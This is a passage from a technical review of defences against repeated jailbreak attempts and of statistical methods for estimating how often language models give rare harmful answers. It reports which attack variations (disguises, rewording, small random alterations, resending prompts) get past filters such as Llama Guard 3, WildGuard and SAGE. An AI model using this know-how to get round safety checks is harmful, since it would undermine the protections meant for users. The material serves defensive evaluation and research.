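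SAGE's effectiveness also depends heavily on the model it protects. Under the disguised attack, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B turned SAGE's instructions into a refusal in 97 percent of draws, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 33 percent. Llama often analysed the request without reaching a clear decision. Zhang and colleagues expected that requiring an explicit verdict would help, but both changes they tried weakened SAGE on all four models, increasing losses by 2 to 64 requests.

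### Fixed verdicts and reworded requests

A fixed verdict stops helping once the attacker changes the text, because the filter checks each version separately. Zhang and colleagues measured this on Llama-3.1-8B by varying the disguise and the wording independently. The table gives the number of requests, out of 100, that produced at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts. SAGE's result differs a little from its result in the temperature comparison because they ran this experiment separately and partly with an earlier version of the disguise.

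| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, unchanged | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Small random alterations | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| New wording each time | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Fixed disguise | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Disguise with new wording each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

For Llama Guard 3, changing the wording inside the disguise raised losses from 13 requests to 57, an increase of 44 (95 percent interval 34 to 54). For SAGE, the same change raised losses by 7 (95 percent interval −2 to 16). SAGE's main weakness was the disguise itself, which raised its losses from 7 to 67 even when the attacker sent the same text every time.

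Retries got more disguised requests past the classifier, Llama Guard 3, when the attacker altered them slightly. When the attacker resent each of the 100 requests unchanged, the classifier blocked 86 every time, let 10 through every time, and gave mixed verdicts on the other 4. With small random alterations, the classifier blocked 97.4 percent of all attempts, but 53 requests got past it at least once. Only 16 of those produced a harmful answer, because the answering model usually refused the rest.

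In principle, a developer could undo the alterations before the request reaches the filter, so that all the versions become the same text. Zhang and colleagues tried a standard clean-up of characters, capital letters and spacing, but all 100 versions of each request remained distinct. The clean-up also raised the success rate of a single attempt on the undefended model from 11.3 to 15.0 percent, because it made the requests easier for the model to interpret.

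The kind of variation that gets past a filter most often depends on the filter. Llama Guard 3 let at least one version through for 53 requests with random alterations and for 86 with new wording. WildGuard, another classifier, did so for 93 requests with random alterations and 67 with new wording when it read the cleaned-up text. Testing a filter against only one kind of variation can therefore make it look much stronger than it is.

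### The case for a separate check

Zhang and colleagues advise developers to screen requests in a separate, deterministic call before the answering model starts to write. If an attacker then resends the same text, the answer may change, but the check gives the same verdict unless small numerical differences alter it. Their results support this advice for unchanged requests. If the attacker rewords the request, a separate check still needs a low miss rate across many versions.

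They also suggest combining a classifier with a self-check, because the classifier did better against the fixed disguise and SAGE did better against random alterations, but they did not test the combination. The disguise with changing wording got past each defence on more than half of the requests, so both might well fail on many of the same requests.

A separate call takes time and computing power, and the researchers did not measure how often it would block legitimate requests. That matters because a filter can have a very low miss rate simply by refusing too much. The experiment covered only open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how large the effect is on current hosted systems.

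Only about a third of the requests lost under SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B produced details an attacker could act on, and on Llama-3.3-70B, 6 of 22 did. The researchers graded these details only in answers that their judge had marked as harmful, so the counts would miss any useful answer that the judge had wrongly passed.

All the main results rely on one judge, a language model whose labels had matched a researcher's reasonably well on 100 answers. None of those answers came from the four models in the experiment or from repeated attempts. When WildGuard relabelled 310,000 answers, its labels matched the main judge's 87.6 percent of the time. Using WildGuard as the judge changed SAGE's losses under the disguised attack by up to 10 requests. A change of that size would not alter the large effect of the disguise on Llama-3.1-8B, but it is another reason not to rank two defences that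 lost 12 and 10 requests.

### Asking for the verdict several times

Combining several sampled verdicts also gives a more stable result. Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, used a separate model to check whether a prompt was dangerous or looked like an attempt to get around safety rules. This model was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which checked each prompt 5 times, or the much smaller Llama-3-8B, which checked it 25 times. Each "yes" added two points and each "no" subtracted one, and the system blocked prompts with a positive total.

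With five votes, at least two "yes" votes block a prompt. If the model votes "yes" nine times in ten, the prompt gets through less than once in 2,000 tries. If it votes "yes" only half the time, the prompt gets through in 19 percent of tries with 5 votes and in about 5 percent with 25. With voting, clear cases therefore get nearly the same verdict every time, but an attacker can still get a borderline prompt past the filter by resending it.

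Armstrong and colleagues tested the system on prompts from the Best-of-N attack. The Claude and Llama versions both blocked all 1,045 successful prompts that the original researchers had published. In a new run of the attack against Llama-3-8B, the Claude version blocked 999 of 1,000 successful prompts and the Llama version blocked 998. Of 250 normal prompts, the Claude version blocked none and the Llama version blocked one.

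They expect the defence to work about equally well at any number of attempts, blocking roughly 99.7 percent of altered prompts and making the attack "500 times or so harder". Blocking 99.7 percent would multiply the number of attempts needed by about 330, and a 500-fold increase would require blocking 99.8 percent. In their own run without the defence, 3.4 percent of the altered prompts produced a harmful answer. If all requests were alike, an attacker would need about 21 attempts for an even chance of success without the defence, and roughly 10,000 with a defence that blocks 99.8 percent.

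But some requests got through more often than others. The Claude version missed five of another 1,000 altered prompts, and four of the five were versions of two requests. One of these was a request for racist abuse, and another version of it was the only prompt that both systems missed in a separate set of 1,590. The multiplier is probably much smaller for requests like this, and larger for requests the filter recognises easily.

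The test also reused prompts from attacks on a model without this defence. An attacker facing the defence could keep the versions that get past it, or vary the request in some other way. Zhang and colleagues tested different filters, but their results suggest that this could matter a great deal. The 250 normal prompts also give little evidence of how often the defence refuses legitimate questions on dangerous subjects, where false refusals are more likely.

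Armstrong and colleagues also used the Llama version to check answers instead of prompts. It blocked only 760 of 1,000 answers that an automatic grader had marked as harmful, though the filter and the grader may have applied different standards. It did block the answers to all three successful prompts that one or the other of the prompt checks had missed. This is encouraging for a system that checks both prompts and answers, but blocking three out of three is compatible with a miss rate as high as 63 percent.

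## Can rare harmful answers be measured before release?

The simplest way to measure a prompt's harm probability p is to draw many completions and count the harmful ones. If there are none in n independent draws, p could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no harmful answer is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. After n harmless draws, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 3/n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three.

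To show with 95 percent confidence that a prompt's probability p of a harmful answer is at most one in a million, a tester needs about three million draws, all of them harmless. Testing the 313 StrongREJECT requests this way would take about 940 million draws. Each of the 313 bounds would still have up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong. For 95 percent confidence that all of them hold at once, each request would need about 8.7 million draws, for a total of about 2.7 billion.

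At a false alarm rate of one in 50,000, the judge would also wrongly flag about 60 of three million harmless draws, and someone has to read those 60 before concluding that the run contained no harmful answers.

### Bounds from plain sampling

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, used a bound that also works when some draws are harmful. It goes back to the statisticians Clopper and Pearson in 1934. If S of n draws are harmful, the upper bound on p with confidence 1 − α is

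B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S)

where B(q; a, b) is the value that a Beta distribution with parameters a and b stays below with probability q. With S = 0 and α = 0.05, this is the rule of three. With one harmful answer the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. The bound assumes nothing about how the model spreads its probability over different texts.

Scholten and colleagues also give a bound for answers scored from 0 to 1. It adds √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) to the observed share of answers above a chosen score. This margin shrinks so slowly that it is still 3.8 percent after 1,024 draws with no harmful answers, whereas the yes-or-no bound is 0.3 percent. For rare harm, a tester is therefore better off fixing a cut-off in advance, counting the answers above it and using the yes-or-no bound.

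Scholten and colleagues applied the yes-or-no bound to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had retrained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model seemed to have forgotten them under greedy decoding, but it still gave correct answers under sampling. For 38 percent of the questions, the upper bound on the chance of a correct answer was above 10 percent. Scholten and colleagues also gave 100 harmful requests to three small chat and language models, which looked less toxic under greedy decoding than under sampling.

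Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested methods for removing knowledge on three benchmarks and found that leaks rose sharply with the number of draws for almost all of them. They object that Scholten and colleagues averaged leakage over single answers, which hides how fast it builds up when someone retries. Their own measure is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, and c of n draws leaked, they estimate the chance of at least one leak in k draws as

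1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. One leak in 200 draws gives an estimate of 32 percent for k = 64. The formula stops at k = n, so a forecast for more draws needs curve fitting of the kind described earlier.

One example shows why repeated-sampling tests need a baseline. The question is which bus route will replace route 666, according to a news article, and the answer is 669. Three models trained to forget the article gave irrelevant text under greedy decoding but produced 669 at least once in 64 draws. A comparison model trained without the article also produced 669 at least once in 64 draws. With that many tries, a model can sometimes guess a short answer it never learned.

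### Drawing from a less safe copy

Plain sampling uses nearly all its computation to generate harmless answers. Importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events, avoids much of this computation by sampling from a second model that gives harmful answers more often and correcting the estimate for the difference between the two models. Angell and colleagues make the second model from the original by weakening an internal signal associated with refusal.

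For every answer x drawn from the less safe copy, they calculate a weight:

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

P(x) is the probability that the original model writes x, and Q(x) is the probability that the copy does. Each is a product of token probabilities, so the tester can calculate it without drawing anything from the original. The estimate from k draws is

estimated p = (1/k) × (sum of w(x) over the harmful answers)

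This estimate is correct on average. The copy produces x with probability Q(x), and x contributes P(x)/Q(x), so Q cancels and leaves P(x). This only requires that the copy can produce every harmful answer the original can.

Take the invented model from the beginning, whose harm probability is 0.001, and suppose the copy begins with "Sure" 40 percent of the time:

| Answer | Probability in the original | Probability in the copy | Weight |
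|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Safety advice | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Any refusal | 0.998 | 0.6 | 1.66 |

A hundred draws from the copy contain about 20 harmful answers. Their weights add up to 20 × 0.005 = 0.1, and dividing by 100 gives 0.001, the correct rate. The number of harmful answers varies by chance, usually between 16 and 24, so the estimate is usually between 0.0008 and 0.0012. Plain sampling needs about 25,000 draws to be that precise.

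Real answers are much longer, and small differences multiply. If the copy makes each of 200 tokens 5 percent more likely than the original does, the weight of the whole text is about one in 17,000. To keep the copy close to the original, Angell and colleagues can mix some of the original's probabilities into each step. They can also let the original take over after the first few tokens, so that the remaining ratios are all 1. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then used one copy per model for all the requests.

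On the StrongREJECT requests, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain draws but needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws. Angell and colleagues could estimate harm probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 draws. At that probability, 500 plain draws would contain no harmful answer 95 percent of the time. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, where it helped most when the behaviour was rare.

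However, they could check the method only on requests where plain sampling had found at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws. Even one harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.000003 to 0.0006. They also report much smaller estimates, including five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which is far too small for their plain sampling to confirm.

### When the weights mislead

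An estimate that is correct on average can still be wrong in almost every run. Suppose the original model has two harmful answers, each with probability 0.0005, so p is 0.001. The copy writes the first in 20 percent of draws and the second once in 100,000 draws. A run of 100 draws will almost always include the first but not the second, giving an estimate of about 0.0005, half the true value. In roughly one run in 1,000, the second answer appears with a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to about 0.5. The tester would probably see many runs that agree with each other and are all too low.

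Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They train the copy to produce the rare event more often, and penalize it for moving too far from the original or concentrating on a few ways of producing the event. They warn that well-behaved weights on the sampled answers don't prove that the copy covers the answers not yet sampled.

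The tests used events with known probabilities, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in a short text. The model assigns that token a probability at every step, even when the token doesn't appear. Adding up these probabilities over ordinary samples gives an accurate reference value for events as rare as one in a billion. Estimating the probability of such a rare event to within 10 percent by counting occurrences would take about 100 billion samples.

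For single-token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 draws per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for the rarest events averaged a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude). Such estimates would be accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

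The probability of a harmful answer is harder to estimate than that of a single token. A tester would need a training signal that favours every kind of harmful answer, and couldn't calculate the true probability by adding up token probabilities. The models tested were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from statistical physics that favour completions that score highly for the behaviour of interest. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their own events, it found none with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

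Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw every token from the original model instead of a less safe copy. They pause at intervals to regroup the unfinished answers, then continue more answers from groups that would otherwise have few and fewer from crowded groups. Each group's total probability stays the same, so the estimate is still correct on average.

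They compared this with the method of Angell and colleagues on three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs:

| p from 10,000 plain draws | Error with a less safe copy | Error with regrouping | Expected error of plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0259 | 31% | 14% | about 9% |
| 0.0379 | 44% | 16% | about 7% |
| 0.0025 | 129% | 26% | about 28% |

The last column gives the standard error of plain sampling for the same 5,120 draws. Neither method clearly improves on it, so this test gives little reason to prefer either one at these probabilities. The comparison may be unfair to Angell and colleagues' method. In this rerun, the copy meant to be less safe gave harmful answers to the first two requests less often than the original model did, which suggests that the settings were poorly chosen.

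Regrouping has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues had a small story-writing model produce toxic text, then lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic. At the lowest cut-off, reusing the old samples from the less safe copy gave an estimate 58 percent below the reference, because the copy had learned to produce only the most toxic stories. Regrouping gave errors of 1 to 14 percent at that cut-off. Safety policies change often enough for this to matter, although a developer could also build a new copy.

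None of these methods corrects the judge's mistakes. In the invented example, a refusal drawn from the copy has a weight of 1.66. If the judge wrongly flags one such refusal among 100 draws, the estimate rises by nearly 0.017, about 17 times the true p. A tester should read the flagged answers with the largest weights first.

A developer could also use importance sampling to estimate how often harmful answers get past an output filter, by counting only those that the filter lets through. But the copy would have to produce the kinds of harmful answer that the filter misses. If it mostly writes typical harmful answers, the filter could look much better than it is.

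### The same request in other words

Each of these estimates applies to one exact prompt. To see how much the wording matters, Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. None of the paraphrases was meant to get around a model's safety training, but many changed p by several orders of magnitude.

For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million. For the worst of 25 paraphrases, it was 28 percent. A user who picked one of the 26 wordings at random would have at least a 1 percent chance of getting a harmful answer, so even a very precise estimate for the original wording would be almost useless for judging the risk.

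Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate the difference, because the winner may owe its place partly to chance. But Angell and colleagues also checked with plain sampling, drawing 100 answers to the original and to the worst paraphrase of each of 100 requests:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
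| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Some of the paraphrases seem milder than the originals. One request asked for help with a dishonest credit card dispute and called it a trick. The paraphrase dropped that word and asked how to proceed legally. A model could reasonably be more willing to answer the second version, so part of the increase may come from a change in meaning. But most of the printed examples keep the harmful aim, and real users would also try softer wording.

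### From tested requests to unseen ones

Nobody can test every wording, so a developer has to estimate the risk from requests outside the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Insurers use it to estimate the size of floods worse than any on record.

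Jones and colleagues start with p for each tested request and convert it to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. The method assumes that, among the highest-scoring requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls linearly as that score increases. It fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to estimate the highest p among a larger number of requests.

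For example, suppose that the top one in 100 requests has p = 10^(−8) and the top one in 1,000 has p = 10^(−4). On this straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here one half. The forecast is then p = 10^(−2) for the worst of 10,000 requests and 10^(−1) for the worst of 100,000. A test with 1,000 requests might find no harmful answer, even though a set of 100,000 would probably contain a request that produces one in a tenth of attempts.

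Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. They generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

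The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If 72 percent of them were within a factor of ten, the other 28 percent must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. With only ten points to fit a line, a different sample of requests can change the slope considerably.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues also replaced p, as this report defines it, with the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information. A model can calculate that probability in a single pass, whereas estimating p by repeated sampling for hundreds of thousands of requests would have taken too much computation. But the same information can appear in many other sentences, so the fixed sentence may have a tiny probability even when p is high.

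They also ran a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword for the substance. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 50 percent. This forecast was easier, though, because the probabilities were larger and the test had only 10,000 requests.

Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimate of p, which covers all the harmful answers the copy can find. If F(t) is the share of requests with p no higher than t, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a higher p is

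1 − F(t)^n

They estimated F from 30 percent of their 7,725 paraphrases, and the estimate predicted the worst cases in the other 70 percent well. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both groups. The test doesn't show how well the method would predict the risk from new subjects.

Unlike Jones and colleagues, they also didn't extend the curve beyond the tested range. If none of about 2,300 tested paraphrases has p above some level, their formula gives zero probability of exceeding it, however many new requests arrive. By the rule of three, up to 0.13 percent of similar requests could still be above that level. A developer could avoid this by using the importance-sampling estimates in the straight-line method, but errors in the ten highest estimates would then affect the forecast.

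Both methods assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and did not include attackers who change their requests after refusals. Such an attacker doesn't sample at random from the developer's list, so the forecast could be far too low.

### Does any harmful answer exist?

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) defines the jailbreak oracle problem as determining whether a model, given a prompt and decoding settings, has any completion that a judge would label harmful and whose probability is above a chosen threshold. A computer can try to solve this by searching the tree of possible completions.

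A fixed threshold would not work, because longer texts have smaller probabilities. If every token in a 200-token answer has probability 0.8, the whole text has a probability of about 4 × 10^(−20). Lin and colleagues therefore set the threshold for an answer of n tokens at

threshold(n) = ε × (average probability of the first n tokens of an answer)

They estimate the average from ordinary harmless prompts. In most of their tests ε is 0.0001, so a harmful text counts if it is at least one ten-thousandth as likely as a typical text of the same length.

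If the search finds a harmful text, anyone with the model can recalculate its probability, and anyone can read it to see whether the judge was right. If it finds none, the strength of that result depends on how much of the tree it covered. A completed search rules out any harmful text above the threshold, provided the judge made no mistakes and the program took no shortcuts that removed a valid path. If time runs out before the search finishes, there may be a harmful text in the part it didn't reach.

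Lin and colleagues searched for harmful answers to 128 harmful prompts on eight open models, with a limit of ten minutes per prompt. The share of prompts for which the search found a harmful answer ranged from 7 percent for Llama 2-7B to 95 percent for Vicuna, an older model with weak safety training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search found a harmful answer for 31 prompts, ran out of time on 89, and finished without finding one for only 8. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it found a harmful answer for 17 prompts, ran out of time on 53, and finished without finding one for 58.

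Plain sampling with a similar computing budget found harmful answers for 12 percent of the prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, about half the 24 percent that the search found. The results also depend heavily on the decoding method. Switching from top-p to top-k sampling on this model raised the share of prompts with a harmful answer to over 90 percent. Finding no harmful answers under one setting is therefore poor evidence that there are none under another.

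In their conference slides, Lin and colleagues show a prompt that produced an unsafe answer on draw 1,431 and conclude that finite sampling cannot establish safety. That is true if safety means that p, the probability of an unsafe answer, is zero. But unlike the oracle's answer, a finite sample can put an upper limit on p.

Lin and colleagues describe ε = 0.0001 as covering harmful answers that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but ε compares the probability of one text with that of another and doesn't give the chance of harm. If a typical text has probability 4 × 10^(−20), a harmful text at the threshold has probability 4 × 10^(−24), so sampling would almost never produce that exact text. A harmful text this unlikely matters only if there are many similar ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes finding a failure from estimating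 how likely it is.

Even if the check finishes and finds no harmful text above the threshold, the total probability of harm, p, may not be small. If a model could write 10^20 different harmful texts, each with probability 10^(−24), all of them would fall below the threshold, but together they would give a harm probability of one in 10,000.

### Access, cost and clean results

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What a clean or low result supports |
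|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Permission to send many requests | About 3 million draws to rule out p above one in a million | p for this prompt and these settings is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence |
| Importance sampling with a less safe copy | Model weights | Hundreds of draws per prompt, plus building the copy | p is probably low, unless the copy misses important harmful answers |
| Regrouping unfinished answers | The model's internal state | About 1,000 draws per prompt in the jailbreak test | p is probably low, unless the harmful answers lie in groups the run missed |
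| Extreme-value forecast | An estimate of p for each tested request | Hundreds or thousands of tested requests | The worst of many similar requests probably has a low p, though the forecast can be far off |
| Jailbreak oracle | Token probabilities throughout the search | Up to ten minutes per prompt on powerful hardware | If the search finishes, no single harmful text is above the threshold; if it times out, the search found none |

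Every entry in the last column also depends on the judge being right. Outside testers of a hosted model can usually use only plain sampling, while its developer can use all five methods.

A developer could use the methods that take less compute to decide which prompts to test with plain draws. If importance sampling gives p = 0.001 for one paraphrase, 3,000 plain draws have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one harmful answer that someone can read. If none appears, the estimate was probably too high or the judge had flagged harmless text. For a prompt with an estimate of one in a billion, the same check would take three billion draws, so the developer would have to trust that the copy had covered the right answers.

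## Does checking several samples before answering help?

A service can also test a prompt when a user sends it. The model writes several answers that nobody will see, a filter checks them, and the service refuses the request if any looks harmful.

### Test answers before the real one

A hypothetical service has its model draw K test answers for each request and refuses if its output filter flags any of them. If all K pass, the model draws one more answer, which the filter also checks before the user sees it.

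A harmful answer gets through only if every test answer passes and the filter then misses a harmful final answer. With harm probability p and miss rate m, the filter flags any one test answer with probability p(1 − m). If the filter's errors are independent and it raises no false alarms, the leak per attempt is

p × m × (1 − p(1 − m))^K

When K = 0, this reduces to p × m, as for an ordinary output filter. The table gives the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts when the filter misses 5 percent of harmful answers.

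| Harm probability | No test answers | 5 test answers | 50 test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 9.5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 29% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 26% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Five test answers work well against a prompt that draws a harmful answer half the time (p = 0.5), because at least one of the five is usually harmful. At p = 0.01, all five are nearly always harmless, so the service responds as it would have without the test. Halving the leak would take about 73 test answers at p = 0.01 and about 730 at p = 0.001. Halving the filter's miss rate would halve the leak at every p.

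Test answers therefore stop prompts that often produce harmful answers but do little against prompts that rarely do. They would help against some of the altered prompts that Best-of-N finds, which worked again 30 percent of the time on average when Hughes and colleagues sent them again. For a prompt that produces a harmful answer 30 percent of the time (p = 0.3), five test answers would prevent 81 percent of the leaks. They would prevent almost none of the leaks from a plain request that produces one harmful answer in several thousand.

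Test answers also limit how much an attacker can gain by finding a better prompt. With five test answers, the attacker's best prompt has a p of about 0.18 and a 30 percent chance of success in 100 attempts. With 50, the best prompt has a p of about 0.02 and the chance is under 4 percent.

All of this assumes that the filter's mistakes on different answers are independent. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 mostly judged the prompt, regardless of the answer. If a filter like that passes every answer to a particular prompt, checking more samples won't catch the harmful ones.

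A larger K requires more computation and causes more false refusals. With five test answers, the service does six times as much generation and filtering for every request, including harmless ones. The model can write the test answers in parallel, but the user sees nothing until the filter has checked them. If the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, the service refuses about 6 percent of harmless requests with five test answers and about 40 percent with 50.

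### Voting over altered copies

A vote avoids most of those false refusals, since a single false alarm can't outvote the other answers. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) combines voting with changes to the prompt. The system makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each, and has the model answer them all. A judge labels each answer as harmful or not, and the system returns a random answer from the majority, which means it returns a harmful answer if most of them are harmful.

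The random changes target attacks that append a string of odd characters to a request. An automated search finds these strings, which tend to stop working when a few characters change. The best-known such attack, GCG, succeeded on 98 percent of requests to the open model Vicuna. When the defence used more than six copies and replaced characters at random, GCG succeeded on less than 1 percent. The defence was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which another model writes a readable, persuasive prompt. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

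Robey and colleagues also calculate a guarantee. They assume that an attack string fails whenever at least a certain number of its characters change, and works otherwise. If a is the chance that one altered copy defeats the attack, the defence succeeds when at least half of the copies do. With K copies, the probability is

sum of C(K, t) × a^t × (1 − a)^(K − t), for t from K/2 (rounded up) to K

With a = 0.8 and ten copies, this comes to 99.4 percent. But the system makes new random changes each time, so someone who sends the same attack 100 times has a 47 percent chance of at least one success. The assumption also rules out rare harmful answers, because it treats every version of a prompt as either always or never producing one.

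Suppose harmful answers are rare on every copy, with p = 0.01, and the service uses five copies. With a perfect judge, harmful answers would win the vote about once in 100,000 attempts. If the judge misses 5 percent of harmful answers, the system may pick one that was wrongly labelled safe. That happens about once in 2,000 attempts, the same rate as with an ordinary output filter and no voting. SmoothLLM therefore helps mainly by breaking fragile attacks, which a plain request doesn't rely on.

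Changing characters also makes prompts harder to understand. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent with 20 copies of each prompt and 5 percent of the characters changed. Robey and colleagues therefore tried a variant that answers the original, unaltered prompt when the vote detects no attack. This variant matched the undefended model on an instruction-following benchmark. As they describe it, though, nothing checks the final answer, so a rare harmful answer would reach the user with its full probability p.

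In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) describe SemanticSmooth, a system that rewrites prompts while trying to keep their meaning. It has seven ways to do this, including summarising, translating and correcting spelling, and a small trained network chooses among them for each prompt. The network tends to choose summarising or reformatting for suspicious prompts, which can remove a misleading story, and only light corrections for ordinary ones.

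They tested it on 50 harmful requests. PAIR attacks aimed directly at the defended system succeeded 34 percent of the time on Vicuna, compared with 76 percent without the defence, and 20 percent of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 52 percent. Performance on ordinary instructions fell only slightly for those two models, but the share of instructions Llama 2 followed correctly dropped from 44.7 to 31.1 percent. The rewriting also takes computation, on top of that needed for the extra answers.

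Zhang and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth under retries, with five copies per attempt and the fixed disguise from their other experiments:

| Model | Harmful draws, undefended | Harmful draws, SemanticSmooth | Requests lost in 100 draws, undefended | Requests lost in 100 draws, SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.95% | 32.55% | 95 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.73% | 33.09% | 96 | 92 |

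If a defence lowers p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.5 to 0.33, a test with one attempt per request would show a third less harm. The defence would make almost no difference to someone with 100 attempts, because the chance that all 100 fail is still practically zero. A defence has to lower p to about 0.01 before all 100 attempts fail with any regularity.

On Gemma-2-9B, checking several samples reduced losses from 97 to 54. For the 43 requests that were no longer lost, p was probably below about 3 percent.

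The test gave SemanticSmooth an advantage that it wouldn't have in real use. Its internal judge reads each answer together with the request, and Zhang and colleagues gave that judge the original request without the disguise. A real service would have only the disguised text. They disclose this but did not rerun the test. The advantage makes the weak results on Llama and Qwen more convincing and the Gemma result less convincing.

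### A limit on the probability of each text

The evidence for voting defences comes from tests. Two other methods are backed by proofs. Both build on an algorithm that Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak published in 2023 for keeping copyrighted material out of a model's output. Both methods draw an answer, compare the probabilities that different models assign to it, and draw again if the comparison suggests a problem.

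Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, wanted to keep a chatbot on its subject, so that nobody could get tax-fraud advice from a health service. Their algorithm, VALID, uses a large general model and a much smaller guide model that has learned only from text on the permitted subject. The large model reads the prompt x and draws an answer y of n tokens. VALID accepts the answer if

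L(y given x) ≤ C^n × G(y)

where L is the probability under the large model, G is the probability under the guide, and C is a limit that the developer chooses. If VALID rejects the answer, the large model draws another, up to T times in all. If none passes, the service abstains.

The guarantee is that, for every possible prompt, the service returns a particular text y with probability at most

T × C^n × G(y)

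In any one round, the service can return y only if the large model draws it, which happens with probability L(y given x), and VALID accepts it. VALID accepts y only if L(y given x) is at most C^n × G(y), so the probability of returning y in any one round is also at most C^n × G(y). There are at most T rounds, so the total probability of returning y is at most T × C^n × G(y).

The guide is not given the prompt, so rewording the prompt cannot raise the limit. Suppose C = 40 and the guide assigns a probability of 0.01 to each token of a 20-token text about tax fraud. The limit is then 0.4 per token. For the whole text, it is about one in 90 million with T = 1 and one in 9 million with T = 10. If the guide assigned each token a probability above 1/40, the limit would exceed 1 and so would not restrict anything.

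T appears in the bound because each retry by the service gives the attacker another chance. Emde and colleagues also show that if each round ends in rejection with probability r, allowing T rounds multiplies the chance of returning an acceptable text by exactly (1 − r^T)/(1 − r), which is also the average number of rounds used. With r = 0.9 and T = 10, the multiplier is about 6.5. It approaches T when nearly every draw is rejected, as may happen under attack.

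The attacker's retries add up in the same way. If the chance of seeing the text in one call is at most e, the chance of seeing it at least once in N calls is at most N × e. For the tax-fraud text with T = 1, a thousand attempts raise the limit from one in 90 million to about one in 90,000. Unlike most defences against retries, this limit holds even if the attacker rewords the request after every refusal, because e covers all prompts.

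However, the limit applies to one exact text at a time, and a model can give the same harmful advice in an enormous number of wordings. Adding up the limits for all of them would bound the harm probability p, but Emde and colleagues say the sum is intractable. They instead report the largest limit among a finite set of off-topic texts. For a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one answer from such a set per year, they suggest a limit of about one in a billion. That limit is low enough for a single text, but in a set of 1,000 texts, each would need a limit of about three in a trillion to guarantee the same rate.

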